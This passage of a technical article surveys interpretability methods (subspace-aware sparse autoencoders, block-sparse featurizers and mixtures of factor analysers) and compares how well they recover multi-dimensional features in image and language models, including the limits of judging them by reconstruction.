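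One block in the image network InceptionV1 shows what the further dimensions can hold. Researchers had already found neurons and sparse autoencoder features there that each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles, but a single 16-dimensional block responded to curves at every angle. As a curve turned through a full circle, the block's contents circled once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These planes held 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance, respectively. When Fel and colleagues kept only the first plane's signal and replaced the rest with noise of equal strength, the second and third planes each held 0.04 percent, so the pattern came from the network, not the method of analysis.

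### Why single directions break up a plane

The three lines from the opening example could be three separate features or pieces of one two-dimensional feature. Dalili and Mahdavi show why an ordinary sparse autoencoder would produce such pieces.

Many of these autoencoders are trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of their coefficients' absolute values. With unit directions along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the coefficients for the point (1, 1) sum to 2. Adding a unit direction along the diagonal reduces that sum to about 1.41. The third direction lowers the loss even though the first two already span the plane, and Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the same holds for features with more dimensions. Autoencoders that fix the number of active directions don't have this penalty, but they may still need many more directions than a feature has dimensions. If only one direction may be active for a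 two-dimensional feature, reconstructing every point to within 1 percent of its length takes about 157 directions, whereas two are enough if both may be active.

Their alternative, the *subspace-aware sparse autoencoder* (SASA), also selects whole groups by length. It adds a penalty on the *nuclear norm* (the sum of the singular values) of each group's reconstruction map. The penalty shrinks directions that contribute little, so a group can end up with fewer dimensions than it started with. On artificial data, the penalty lowered the average effective rank of groups that held a one-dimensional feature from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still well above one. Groups that held an eight-dimensional feature stayed at 7.9.

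The paper also proves a recovery theorem for a single feature whose values are spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace. If only one group may be active at a time, the groups are wide enough, and the penalty is not too strong, then every solution with the lowest possible loss uses the same group for essentially all inputs, and that group spans exactly the feature's subspace. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches such a solution. It also doesn't cover sums of several features, the case where the subspaces can outnumber the dimensions.

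The GPT-2 results are therefore more relevant to real networks. Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three kinds of sparse autoencoder that had the same number of directions. For each of ten families of words, such as weekdays and countries, they selected the SASA group that best detected the family, or up to six autoencoder directions, and trained a classifier to tell which member was present. Accuracy was 86.2 percent with SASA and 68.9 percent with the best autoencoder. SASA's reconstructions were slightly worse, preserving 98.7 percent of the model's predictive performance, while the autoencoders preserved at least 99.6 percent. Its groups were also somewhat harder to describe in words, perhaps because one group can hold several related values.

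They also projected groups out of Mistral 7B. Removing the group that best detected month names lowered the probability of a month name, where one was expected, from 86.1 to 40.9 percent. Removing the weekday group lowered the probability of a weekday name from 90.0 to 45.2 percent. Removing a group for a different concept left these probabilities at 84.7 and 88.9 percent. This is close to a double dissociation, and much better evidence about the network than reconstruction. But the model still assigned the right kind of word a probability above 40 percent, so other directions must carry some of the same information.

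### Regions instead of sums

A *mixture of factor analysers* starts from a different assumption. It divides the space into regions, each with a centre μ_k and a few local directions W_k, and models a representation as

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

for one region k. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted such models to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with up to 32,000 regions and ten local directions in each. The model assigns each representation a probability of belonging to every region, and rebuilds it from the regions in proportion.

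A block-sparse featurizer splits a vector into several parts that are all present at once, whereas a mixture assigns it to one region. As Fel and colleagues point out, a probability split between two regions means that it is uncertain which one is right, not that both are present. On their artificial data, the mixture recovered features with an R² of 0.38. Using its learned subspaces in a sum raised this to 0.88, so the subspaces were useful but the mixture combined them wrongly. This test assumes that representations are sums, so it doesn't show whether those of language models are.

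Shafran and colleagues tested their regions with the interchange interventions of the MIB benchmark, using a learned mask to select which centres and local directions to swap. In Gemma, the mixture scored 85.7 percent for a city's continent, compared with 84.2 for DAS and 71.7 for sparse autoencoder features. For the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, it scored 80.2, while DAS scored 92.0. When the mask could select only centres, the continent score stayed at 86 but the position score fell to 39. The region a vector occupies evidently carries most of the model's information about the continent, while the information about the answer's position depends on where the vector lies within that region.

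Each vector belongs to one of these regions instead of having a component in each, so the regions are not the parts of a direct sum. A region around μ_k is also generally not a subspace, because it doesn't contain the origin. Nor do regions correspond one-to-one with concepts. For 61 percent of the regions that Shafran and colleagues examined, at least one of the three nearest neighbours had the same theme.

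### Split and mixed blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) later found, in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that blocks often fail to match features one to one, even on artificial data. They trained the Grassmannian version on a similar collection of 128 shapes, using 256 three-dimensional blocks with four active, which should suit the data well. Average recovery was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Grouping the autoencoder's directions afterwards, by how often they were active together, raised its score to 0.60–0.65. When some features tended to occur together, the blocks still scored 0.77, but the grouped directions dropped to 0.41–0.59.

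The main failure was that some features were split between two blocks, usually almost perpendicular to each other, with each block holding a different part of the shape. The features that split varied across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, and every feature had its own block in at least one run. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting, and allowing more active blocks made it worse.

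Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem with a new selection rule that goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any that overlaps too much with one already chosen. This makes the rule less likely to choose two blocks for the same feature. On the data with correlated features, the share of well-recovered shapes rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

Blocks also merged features. When every block was three-dimensional, one block sometimes held three separate line segments. Mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions did not fix this under any of the four selection rules tested. Features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there.

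Splitting and merging both complicate the estimate that visual concepts have two to four dimensions. If a concept is split between two blocks, each block has fewer dimensions than the concept, and if a block holds several concepts, it has more than any one of them. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw signs of splitting in real models too. In DINOv3 and CLIP, they had to remove quite a few blocks at once before they could see the effect on a chosen set of features.

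In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) examined whether the groups are coherent. They trained models with 75 groups on DINOv3 and collected the image regions that activated each group most strongly. AI reviewers then judged whether pairs of these regions shared something specific, such as a type of object, a part or a material. For the vanilla featurizer, only 59.9 percent of pairs did. Some groups responded to unrelated things, such as fingers and sky. Some mixing is to be expected when so few groups cover so many kinds of content, so the figure may not apply to models with thousands of groups.

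Their remedy uses outlines of labelled objects during training. Each group starts from the main directions of one object category, and extra loss terms reward groups for capturing the difference between an object and its surroundings. This raised coherence to 93.4 percent. A model with the same extra terms but the ordinary starting point reached only 67.9 percent, so the starting directions probably matter a lot. This fits Jerpelea and Ananthram's finding that features settle early. When the researchers withheld half the categories from the guidance, coherence was 79.9 percent, still well above the unguided model. But guided groups partly reflect the categories that people chose, so their coherence is weaker evidence that the network itself has those parts.

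### What good reconstruction leaves untested

In a comparison with 4,096 groups, Chang and Krutsylo's unguided model explained 80.35 percent of the variance, and their guided model explained 76.94 percent. But a single guided group captured 42.77 percent of the difference between an object and its surroundings, twice as much as a single unguided group. The unguided model therefore spread each object over more groups, even though its reconstruction was better.

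Good reconstruction shows that a few blocks at a time can rebuild most of a representation, but not that they are the right blocks, because different divisions can rebuild the same vector equally well, as (1, 1) illustrates. The part that a reconstruction misses may also matter. Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's representations more and more coarsely and found that classification hardly suffered down to an R² of 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9. A featurizer that explains 80 percent of the variance could therefore omit something that only some tasks need.

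Removing or swapping a block tests more, but the result is harder to interpret than with a direct sum. In a direct sum, each part is a fixed linear function of the vector, so it is clear what deleting that part means. When blocks overlap, a block's part also depends on which other blocks are active. If (1, 1) came from the first two lines, deleting the third line's contribution should change nothing, but projecting out the third line deletes the entire vector. Dalili and Mahdavi removed their month and weekday groups by projection, so they also removed anything other groups contributed along the same directions. Subtracting only the contribution that the autoencoder assigns to a group would avoid this, but the result would then depend on whether the autoencoder had divided the vector correctly.
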